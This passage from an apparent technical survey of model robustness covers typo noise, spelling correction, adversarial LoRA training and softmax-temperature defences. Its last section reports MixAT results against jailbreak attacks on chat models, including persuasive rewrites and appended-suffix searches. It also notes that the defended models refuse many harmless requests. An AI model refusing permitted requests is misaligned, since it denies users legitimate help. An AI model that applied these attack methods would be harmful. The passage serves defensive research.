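The tokeniser doesn't explain GPT-3.5's greater robustness either. Keyboard slips in every English word raised the average number of tokens per word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 copes much better even though its input is almost as fragmented. Differences in training data are a plausible explanation, although Peters and Martins leave the cause open. If the training data contained many typos, these models learned from noisy text even though nobody added noise deliberately. Swapped letters would then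 not be held-out noise for GPT-3.5, as they are for a model trained on carefully edited text.

### Reddit comments and tweets

The larger models also did better on social media. On the Reddit comments that Michel and Neubig collected, GPT-3.5 scored 81.3 from English to French, followed by Tower (80.7), NLLB (79.2) and OPUS (77.5). GPT-3.5 led OPUS by 3.8 points, compared with 1.1 on clean text. About 2% of the English words are misspelled, and OPUS has a slope of −71 for swaps in this language pair, so misspellings should lower its score by roughly 1.5 points, which would account for about half of the additional gap. Slang, names and informal style probably explain much of the rest. Training on Reddit data raised both OPUS and NLLB by nearly two points, so NLLB still benefited from examples of similar text despite its larger size.

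Tweets with hand-corrected versions allow a more direct test. Peters and Martins translated each tweet in its original and corrected form. They had no human translations for comparison, so they used a model that estimates quality without them, and scored both translations against the corrected tweet. From English to German, the original spelling lowered scores by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 lost about a sixth as much as OPUS here, but only a nineteenth as much under letter swaps. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the large model's advantage seems smaller on real tweets than on artificial typos.

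### Correcting the text first

A separate spelling corrector can clean the text before the main model reads it. Peters and Martins tried a fast spell checker and a fine-tuned language model with 1.2 billion parameters. When at least half the words contained typos, correcting them with the language model raised OPUS's English-French score by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. A strong translator can already interpret most typos, so the corrector's mistakes outweigh its help.

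On Reddit comments, both correctors lowered every model's score by at least one point. With Tower as the translator, the larger corrector improved 29% of the translations and made 35% worse. A system that corrected only the sentences that needed it would do better, but it would have to identify them in advance, which is the same problem a router faces.

Correction was also unreliable for question answering. Zhu and colleagues found that a spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost to keyboard slips on passage questions, but lowered accuracy further for swaps, which it often changed to the wrong word. When Llama rewrote its own input, accuracy on these questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it changed details that the answers depended on. Each condition had only 100 questions, but that fall is too large to be due to chance.

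### Noise training with few examples

Pretrained models often need further training for a particular task, sometimes on only a few hundred examples. *Small Data, Big Noise* tests whether adversarial training helps at this stage. Most of its experiments use LoRA, which leaves a model's weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two small trainable matrices.

The basic version shifts every number in the token vectors by 0.0001 in the direction that raises the loss. A typo that breaks up a token moves its vector much further than this, so a second version also trains on character edits. It picks one type of edit at random, applies it at every possible position in the text x, and keeps the altered text z with the highest value of

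⟨g, E(z) − E(x)⟩

E gives the token vectors and g is the gradient of the loss on the clean text. As in Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack on translation models, one gradient is enough to rank all the edits without running the model separately for each.

The next table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, after training on 1,000 word pairs to identify how the words' meanings are related.

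| Training | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Random vector shifts | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Adversarial vector shifts | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Adversarial vector shifts and character edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Shifting the vectors barely helped. Adding character edits recovered 15% to 19% of the accuracy lost to typos, with almost no loss on clean text. But all three test edits were among the seven types used in training, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against types of noise absent from training. Training took about 47% longer per batch than ordinary LoRA.

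For tasks with written answers, a third version uses GPT-5.2 to alter each training question in several ways and trains on the altered copy with the highest loss. With 200 training questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 47.4% to 69.0% under keyboard slips and from 58.0% to 72.8% on clean text. Most of the gain under slips therefore came from learning the task better, but the drop in accuracy caused by slips still shrank from 10.6 points to 3.8. GPT-5.2 determined the kinds of alteration, so these may have included keyboard slips.

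Similar caution applies to the paper's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. Vector shifts raised LoRA's accuracy by 17 to 19 points on text with altered words, but by 24 points on clean text, while full fine-tuning gained about one point on both. LoRA may simply have had more left to learn from the small training set.

### Defences that never train on attacked text

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compares eight defences for BERT-like classifiers. None trains on text altered by an attack, so both test attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, count as held out. Without a defence, RoBERTa's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 93.8% to 7.8% under TextFooler and to 31.5% under TextBugger. Three methods that train on altered token vectors scored 6% to 9% under TextFooler and 34% to 37% under TextBugger, and took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long to train.

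A much simpler method reached 45.6% and 56.8% with only 10% more training time. During training, it divides the model's class scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(scores / T), with T = 10

Wang and Lin attribute the gain to less overconfident predictions. Their own variant raises T slightly when a prediction is uncertain, to at most about 10.35 with two classes. It gained up to four more points on two-class tasks.

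However, both attacks use the model's probabilities to guide their search. A model trained with its scores divided by ten tends to learn larger scores. If it later runs without the division, its probabilities may hardly change until its answer does, which gives the attacker little guidance. As with SHIELD's random heads, the gain may therefore not extend to typos. Testing the method on fixed noise, and against an attacker who rescales the probabilities, would show how much of the gain reflects real robustness.

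### Mixed noise for sentence vectors

In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) used mixed-noise training to make sentence vectors more stable. They left BERT fixed and trained a small network to compress its sentence vector from 768 numbers to 128. They altered 70% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each training sentence by deleting them, masking them or replacing them with synonyms. One part of the loss trained the network to match each altered sentence with its original rather than with other sentences in the batch, and another trained it to reconstruct the original BERT vector.

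In the test, the system had to pick out the original of an altered sentence from 3,000 candidates. With 90% of the content words masked, it succeeded 66% of the time, while the best of three other sentence encoders did so 16% of the time. With the words deleted, the figures were 47% and 13%. With synonyms, they were closer, at about 90% and 84%, and under light noise the systems differed little.

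The test varied the amount of noise but used the same three noise types as training and nearly the same matching task. A sentence that has lost 90% of its content words has lost most of its meaning, so the network may identify it by the remaining function words. Heydari and colleagues did not test whether the new vectors improve classification or any other practical task, nor did they compare the mixture with training on one noise type.

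### Mixed attacks on chat models

The strongest recent evidence for mixing comes from chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. *MixAT* combines persuasive rewrites of such requests with small changes to the model's token vectors. Its main measure is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds, which is 100% minus worst-case accuracy. The evaluation used 40 requests, each tried directly and with six attacks, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

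| Model | No defence | Vector changes only | Rewrites only | Both, in separate batches | Vector changes added to rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | – | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | – | 7.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training on both kinds in separate batches, the closest equivalent to mixed-noise training. Adding vector changes to the rewrites reduced the number of failed requests by a further three on Zephyr and five on Llama. The paper's text gives 12.5% rather than 15.0% for Zephyr, a difference of one request.

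Training on vector changes and training on rewrites protect against different attacks, including some held out of training. On Zephyr, an attack that keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds worked 55% of the time after training on vector changes alone and 15% after training on rewrites alone. An attack that searches for text to append worked 12.5% of the time after training on vector changes alone and 55% after training on rewrites alone. After training on both, the rewriting attack worked 0% of the time and the appending attack 12.5%. Adding the appending attack to training lowered its success rate to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as long.

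However, the models also refuse many harmless requests. On a test of harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, Zephyr's rate of helpful answers fell from 98.8% to 74.0%, Llama's from 98.0% to 40.0% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 98.8% to 47.2%. As with the spam filters, a low failure rate means less when the system also blocks much of what it should allow. Training only on vector changes caused similar refusals without the same protection, so a greater tendency to refuse does not fully explain the mixture's advantage.

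The balance can be adjusted after training. The defence uses LoRA, so the trained model's weights are W + AB, where W is the original matrix and AB the learned addition. Multiplying the addition by λ gives

W + λAB = (1 − λ)W + λ(W + AB)

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the original and the defended model, much like AdpMixup's mixture of adapters. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of general ability. But *MixAT* uses the same λ for every request, so it is still unknown whether setting λ separately for each request would avoid more of the needless refusals.
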